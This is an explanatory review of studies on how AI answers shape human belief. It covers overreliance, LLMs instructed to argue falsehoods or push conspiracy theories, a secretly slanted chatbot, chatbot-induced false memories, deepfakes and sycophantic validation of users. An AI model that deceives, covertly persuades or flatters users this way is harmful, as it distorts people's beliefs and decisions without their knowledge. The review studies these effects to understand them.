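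Each score is the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People's ratings scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only about half right, so people used to better answers would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

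In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that the models had reworded to sound more or less certain and to be longer or shorter. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer answers more. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest version had about nine and gave no reasons. Yet people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54%) than with the shortest (57%).

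People do pay attention to hedges, but Sadi and colleagues found that chatbots often leave them out of wrong answers. Chatbots also don't reliably correct their confidence after a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and LLMs both overestimated how well they would do on quizzes and similar tasks. When the researchers asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people lowered their estimates.

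Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its real confidence by looking only at responses where the two already matched. People were better at judging which of these answers were right, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

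### Giving up "I don't know"

If an AI answer makes people more confident, it should also make them less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, using the six film questions described earlier. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

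| Share of questions declined | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: on request, confidence rated | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, payment reminders | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

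In the fourth row, among people who had money at stake, those without AI declined to answer 41% of the time and those with AI only 8%. The last experiment imitated search engines that display an AI summary whether or not the user wants one. People who had not asked for advice stopped answering "I don't know" just as readily as people who had.

When nothing was at stake in the last experiment, people who saw AI answers got 7% of the questions right, while people who saw none got 27% right. Those who saw AI answers attempted far more questions but got fewer right in total, so the AI must have led some of them to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have got right, not just on ones they would have skipped.

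Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when the AI gives them fluent advice. The confidence ratings from the second experiment allow a simpler explanation. The AI may have left the threshold where it was and raised people's confidence above it. When rewards and penalties are equal, people gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% likely to be right. Those with AI advice and money at stake were right 17% of the time but rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering would have seemed worthwhile even by that standard.

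This confidence cost people money. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8%, and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

AI help can also make people more confident in their own abilities. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from ChatGPT or not, and the advice raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing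 step, which is an omission error.

### When checking isn't worth it

Some researchers think that accepting an answer without checking is often just a sensible way to save effort. Suppose that a chatbot's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error 90% of the time, and acting on the error would waste an hour. On average, checking then saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes. It makes sense to do a check that takes one minute and to skip one that takes five. More generally, a check is worthwhile when

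chance of error × chance of catching it × harm from the error > cost of checking.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Skitka's students did better with the aid than without it, even though they followed about half of its errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues put money at stake in the third experiment, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, and they believed that nearly a fifth of its instructions were wrong. Skipping the check made sense only if the disadvantage of glancing away outweighed the benefit, which is possible because it interrupted the joystick task. Saving effort also doesn't explain why people in the film experiments became so confident, since someone who skips a check to save time should remember that they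 haven't checked. But these people may have had good experiences with chatbots, which would make high confidence in an unchecked answer reasonable even if it turned out to be misplaced.

In a better test, researchers would tell people how often the AI is wrong, then separately vary the effort of checking and the penalty for a mistake. If people are weighing these sensibly, they should check whenever the expected benefit outweighs the effort, and their confidence in unchecked answers should match the accuracy they were told. If they are biased towards the machine, they should keep accepting errors even when checking takes almost no effort and the penalty is large, or remain more confident than the stated accuracy justifies. The video study by Møller and colleagues gave participants easy access to the evidence, but the researchers did not tell them that the assistant had become deceptive, so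 people who trusted it may have been reasoning well from its earlier record.

### Who is more easily misled?

Some people are much more susceptible than others. In Skitka's simulator, 23% of the students with the aid obeyed all six of its wrong instructions, while one student out of 39 obeyed none. If every student had been equally likely to obey each wrong instruction, only about 8% would have obeyed all six.

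Personality tests do little to explain such differences. Skitka gave the students in the imaginary engine emergency a test of the five major personality traits and another of their need for quick, definite answers. Only closed-mindedness had a statistically significant link to siding with the computer. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people, and one weak link among about ten tested could easily be a coincidence.

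Attitudes to the machine seem to matter more. In the simulator, students who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variation, but the figure is imprecise because there were only 39 students. ScienceBlog's *AI Tools Make Workers Less Critical, More Confident, Microsoft Study Finds* describes a survey of more than 300 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output. The survey can't show which came first. Colombatto and colleagues found that people asked for advice more when they had high confidence in the AI and low confidence in themselves.

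In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) were harder to mislead. Part of this is probably due to skill at puzzles rather than resistance to AI as such. People who are good at puzzles are more likely to work out the right answer themselves, which gives them a specific reason to reject a wrong one.

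The same distinction may explain why domain knowledge protects people unevenly. The pilots knew the correct procedure for an engine fire and still obeyed the false warning. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. By contrast, the deceptive video assistant did little harm to people who had watched the relevant part of the video. Expertise seems to help most when people have used it to work out their own answer, which they can then compare with the machine's.

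## Can a chatbot argue people into a false belief or a false memory?

Chatbots can argue people into both false beliefs and false memories, at least when people discuss the subject with them. In most of the experiments below, researchers set up an AI system to push a particular claim or opinion, so the results are better evidence of what a propagandist could achieve than of the harm done by unintentional errors.

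### Competing with paid humans

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM with paid human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

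People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the human persuaders. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, these rates overstate the effect of the persuasion, because some people would have answered wrongly anyway. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the right answers people would otherwise have given. The human persuaders lowered it by about half as much.

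Judging by the same figures, the truth seems to have been easier to argue for. Out of every 100 answers, Claude corrected about 12 of the 30 that people would have got wrong (41%) and turned about 15 of the 70 they would have got right into wrong answers (22%). Some of this gap may be due to guessing. People had only two options, so many of their wrong answers were probably guesses, and a guess is easier to change than something a person knows. Jones and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the truth, of about 10 points.

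Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. People followed Claude 60.5% of the time after an exchange in which it argued against the right answer and they stayed at least 80% sure of that answer, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resisting a human in the same way made no measurable difference. Jones and colleagues' students, by contrast, did not become warier after resisting a bad argument unless they also learned the correct answer. Liu and colleagues' comparison was exploratory. People who catch one error may also know enough to catch others, but if that explained the drop, a similar drop should have appeared with human persuaders.

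### Conspiracy theories

Much of the early research on AI persuasion was encouraging. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue either for the theory or against it, and in most versions they allowed it to lie. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. An automated fact-check classified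 about nine in ten of the theories as false.

| Average change in belief, in points | AI told to argue for the theory | AI told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

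In the first two rows, the rise and the fall are too close to tell apart, so on average falsehoods persuaded about as well as truths. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the false theory moved many people slightly towards believing it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

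One participant was initially 49% sure that the government uses aircraft to spray chemicals ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims.

Everyone the AI had misled received such a correction. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started, and Costello and colleagues conclude that it more than undid the deception. But people who had heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point, so the misled group may have kept part of what the AI told them. Psychologists call it "continued influence" when information still affects people's judgment after they have learned and accepted that it is false. The comparison between the two groups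 is only suggestive, because the correction dealt with the specific false claims, while the other conversation dealt with the whole theory.

The researchers corrected people within minutes, as ethics required, so the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would have lasted.

Belief also changed more than people's willingness to act on it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models raised belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

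Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them. In 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, because it could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately would not expose such an argument. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote a theory even without this instruction, and people assigned to hear it argue for one believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

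In the first two experiments, people also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so when the AI argued for one, it was partly agreeing with them.

### Why false claims work

Liu and colleagues suggest that LLMs persuade by sounding certain. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage.

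Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a different explanation in a much larger set of conversations. They had newer models and several groups of people argue for British policy positions, then measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. AI moved it by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models used fewer words expressing extreme certainty than the humans did, so a confident style can't explain their lead.

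The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the kinds of human and AI persuader, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the claims themselves may not be the cause.

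False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). Policy opinions aren't true or false, so the experiment didn't measure false beliefs directly. But it helps explain Costello and colleagues' results, since nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat.

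The effects faded considerably. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. When offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than a comparison group. The remaining 1.9-point change in opinion is still useful evidence that some people were persuaded, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to stick to their new answers months later.

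### False memories

A misleading question can alter what a witness remembers. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "collided".

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which Loftus also worked on, started the research on chatbots and false memories. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of a shop robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. One was about a camera near where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot. Some people answered in a written survey, some to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some to an LLM chatbot that told them their answers were right and added invented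 details. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

| False memories on the five misleading items | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey and the scripted chatbot asked the same questions and had similar effects, so the chat format probably added little. The LLM's agreement and embellishment caused the larger increase in false memories. Chan and colleagues emphasise that these false memories were just as common a week later. But errors among people who weren't questioned nearly doubled over that week, so the LLM's effect relative to that group shrank from about 26 points to 16.

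Some of these answers may not have been memories, because participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot and may have repeated what it told them instead of what they recalled seeing. But they were about twice as confident in the false details as the group that was not questioned, which suggests that many did believe them.

Later experiments left out the interrogation. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then do nothing more, read an AI summary of it, or discuss it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false details. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased them too, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase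 was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In other circumstances, a summary can distort memory. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Georgetown and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of videos reduced eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%.

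Pictures can have a similar effect. In Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok's *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people looked at photographs and later saw either the same ones or AI-altered versions. The MIT Media Lab reports that altered photographs that AI had also turned into videos had the strongest effect, roughly doubling false recollections compared with the originals.

Chatbots can also help witnesses remember. In Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, a chatbot asked mock witnesses a series of brief questions soon after the event, and these witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person. The harm in Chan and colleagues' experiment came from false suggestions and the chatbot's endorsement of them.

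AI can also fabricate recordings of events that never happened. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes, or synthetic recordings of real people, about invented scandals involving Irish politicians. The researchers showed the stories to 443 people and asked whether they remembered the events. According to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025), 6% falsely remembered an event described only in text, compared with 14% for home-made audio or video and 25% for a deepfake made with a paid service.

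Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more potent than text, although those percentages seem to show that they are far more potent. The fakes made people less willing to vote for one politician, Simon Harris, but had no effect for the other, Mary Lou McDonald. More than three-quarters of participants picked out the fake story when asked directly, although a third also picked a true one. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, likewise found that people believed deepfakes about as often as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio.

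Studies disagree about whether correction undoes the effects of false information. Murphy and colleagues followed up 300 people and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories after they had learned the truth. But fact-checks restored only part of a politician's reputation in an experiment described by Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

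### When nobody asked for the argument

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to focus on a subject the researchers had chosen or asked them to name. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot could do without directing people's attention this way. They built their own chatbot, with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota took part. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

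The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed about 21 votes in 100 and the covert campaign about 1, though the true effect of the covert campaign could be zero.

Most of the covert campaign never reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those people:

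0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect had probably worn off too, because many were weeks old when the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last day, the same calculation gives 0.14. The researchers dropped a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

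The campaign's weak effect was probably not due to its secrecy. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and gave some of them a version instructed to present social media favourably. That version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The slant worked better when people were concentrating on the subject. People in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted about autumn did, but it still changed their opinions.

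Consent matters because a chatbot cannot make people stay for an argument. People in the covert group became slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although they didn't send measurably fewer messages during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would risk losing users or being found out. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that sustained conversations like those in their experiments are hard to bring about unless someone pays for them.

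The limit on covert persuasion may not apply to false answers. Velez and colleagues tested an opinion that users seldom asked about, so the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. Someone who asks whether chemtrails are real has already chosen the subject, which is much closer to Costello and colleagues' experiments.

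## Does flattery make people surer of false beliefs?

People are surer of their views after talking to a chatbot that researchers have told to flatter them than after talking to one that disagrees. Ordinary chatbots also side with their users more than other people do, but their effect on confidence is smaller and less consistent. In the largest experiment on decisions, ordinary chatbots moved people away from their first inclinations.

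### How often chatbots take the user's side

In their March 2026 *Science* study of personal advice, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They call this "social sycophancy" because the model affirms the user, but not necessarily what the user said. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" both contradicts and flatters the user.

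Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the user on 51% of posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole that the community had judged to be in the wrong. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

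In an example from The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top answer on Reddit said there were no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

These rates include only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On the general requests, the typical model gave such a reply to about 885 of 3,027 queries, so most of its replies took no clear side.

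Other researchers use "sycophancy" for different things. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, use it for affirming what a user believes regardless of whether it is correct. They test for it by adding a wrong belief to a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes defining it as affirming the user in place of independent judgment or appropriate correction, whether or not the model makes a factual error. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions, several of which mention insincerity or the hope of gain, and it is hard to say whether a program can have either. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that none of the automated measures it reviewed asked people whether they perceived the model as sycophantic,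 and suggests calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" when people haven't been asked this.

The choice of definition affects the results. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have the same overall score and fail for different reasons. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their hidden instructions.

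| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Replies that validated the user | Said the user was not at fault when told either side of the same conflict | Correct after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 50% | 19% | 82% |
| None added | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 94% | 41% | 45% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 94% | 63% | 9% |

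The two flattering versions validated users equally often, but one abandoned far more correct answers when users pushed back. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without pushback, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable.

Current models vary widely in how often they change an answer to agree with the user. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. When a model answered consistently, they started a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite answer. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its answer 5% of the time, and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, did so 56% of the time. More capable models generally reversed their answers less often. The GPT and Gemini models averaged 12% and 11%, but most of these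 were smaller versions, and the researchers tested no Claude models.

If someone asks whether a choice about their education or relationships is good, their preference is relevant to the answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that a reversal can only reflect sycophancy because the user gave no new information. Models reversed themselves most on education (39%) and relationships (32%), and least on the environment (7%), where one person's preference matters less.

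Models don't seem to be getting more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of this approval. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit post whose author other users had blamed, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

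| Difference between approving and disapproving replies | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, probably because they knew more about what had happened than a chatbot could tell them. Even these effects were substantial for a single short conversation. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

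In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who were told it came from a person trusted the source more, rated the same advice more highly and were more willing to ask for advice again. But neither the label nor a warm, human-like tone made a detectable difference to how far the reply changed participants' judgment of the conflict. Those who were told the advice came from an AI were influenced by it even though they trusted the source less, much as Jones and colleagues' students often followed an adviser they rated as unreliable.

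These experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear whether approval raised people's conviction that they were right or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while another group had no chatbot. The neutral version used a second pass by the model to remove validating language from its replies. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more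 certain than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked to a neutral one.

These results suggest that much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from disapproval making people doubt themselves. But people may have heard approval in the neutral chatbot's replies too, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the effect of approval.

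There may also be no fact about who is right in a conflict. The experiments with imagined conflicts at least had the Reddit verdict as an outside standard, though it reflects the norms of one online community. The live chats had no such standard, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. Some of those participants really were in the right. The live experiment therefore shows that approval left people more convinced they were right than disapproval did, but not that they were wrong.

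Programming offers a clearer test, because a program either works or it doesn't. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), beginners used an LLM to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. When the LLM was highly sycophantic, it reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did poorly. Most said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

### Praise or one-sided facts

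Flattery usually combines praise for the person with reasons to think they are right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, designed to separate the two. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views, while a comparison group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

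Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging one had the opposite effect. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, which split each type of chatbot into one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. The effect on attitudes came mainly from the one-sided facts, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

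This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that a chatbot restricted to accurate claims could still promote conspiracy theories by choosing which facts to mention. It also means removing compliments from a chatbot's replies might do little to protect people's beliefs if its choice of facts remained slanted.

People were poor at noticing the slant when it favoured them. They viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described models that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair", and advice swayed people more when they thought its source was objective.

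The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect when they compared three weeks of sycophantic conversations with neutral ones (d = 0.06).

In all three political experiments, the validating chatbot was following the researchers' instructions. The first two also included a standard chatbot without such instructions, which had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the results. This may be because the topics were familiar. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns and abortion many times, so they wouldn't learn much from a mild slant in a short chat.

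### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed mathematically that one-sided examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be flattered. Their imaginary user updates beliefs using Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

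Here is an example with invented numbers. A hundred people wonder whether their headaches come from lack of sleep or from coffee. The true cause is lack of sleep, but based on what they know so far, each is 30% sure it is sleep and 70% sure it is coffee. Each asks a chatbot for an example of someone with similar headaches. If sleep is the cause, 80% of examples will point to sleep and 20% to coffee. If coffee is the cause, those percentages are reversed.

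An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the real world, so 80 people see one that points to sleep. Their belief in sleep rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

The other 20 people see an example that points to coffee, and their belief that sleep is the cause falls to about 10%. The average belief in the true cause rises from 30% to 52%, and further examples would bring it close to 100%.

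A sycophantic chatbot instead asks each person what they think, then draws an example as if that person were right. Batista and Griffiths assume that people who are 30% sure of sleep name it 30% of the time, so 30 of the 100 people say sleep and 70 say coffee. An example pointing to sleep goes to 24 of the 30 (80%) and 14 of the 70 (20%). Those 38 people are now 63% sure that sleep is the cause, and the other 62 are about 10% sure. The average is still 30%, so the group has learned nothing about the cause of its headaches.

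The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Call the hypothesis *h*, the example *d*, and what people knew at the start *d₀*. The chatbot draws each example from the hypothesis the person named, *h\**, so the probability that a randomly chosen person sees *d* is

p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h\**) p(*h\** | *d₀*), added up over all the hypotheses people might name.

This is also the quantity that Bayes' rule divides by when someone updates on *d*. To get the average belief in *h* after the update, multiply each possible updated belief by the probability of seeing that example, and add up the results:

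Σ p(*d*) × [p(*d* | *h*) p(*h* | *d₀*) ÷ p(*d*)] = p(*h* | *d₀*) × Σ p(*d* | *h*) = p(*h* | *d₀*).

The two p(*d*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1, which leaves the belief people started with.

Each person's experience is very different from the average. Suppose that the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the hypothesis the person first named. After *n* examples, the logarithm of their belief in any hypothesis *h* is, apart from a constant,

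log p(*h* | *d₀*) + log p(*d₁* | *h*) + … + log p(*dₙ* | *h*).

Over many examples, this sum grows largest for whichever hypothesis the examples came from, which is the truth with an unbiased chatbot and the person's own guess with a sycophantic one. In the headache example, the average belief in the truth stays at 30%, but 30 people end up almost certain that sleep is the cause and 70 almost certain that it is coffee.

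The result assumes that people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone named the likelier cause instead, all 100 would say coffee, and the average belief in sleep would drop to about 20% after one example and towards zero after many. If coffee had been the true cause, the same chatbot would then have led everyone to the right answer. The result also assumes that people think the examples are a fair sample. Someone who knew that the chatbot chose examples to match their guess would not become more confident after seeing them. Simulations of delusional spirals apply a similar model of a rational user to long conversations.

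### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, the rule was that the numbers had to increase, but people tended to guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and to test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. These sequences also fit the real rule, so people took the results as confirmation of their guess.

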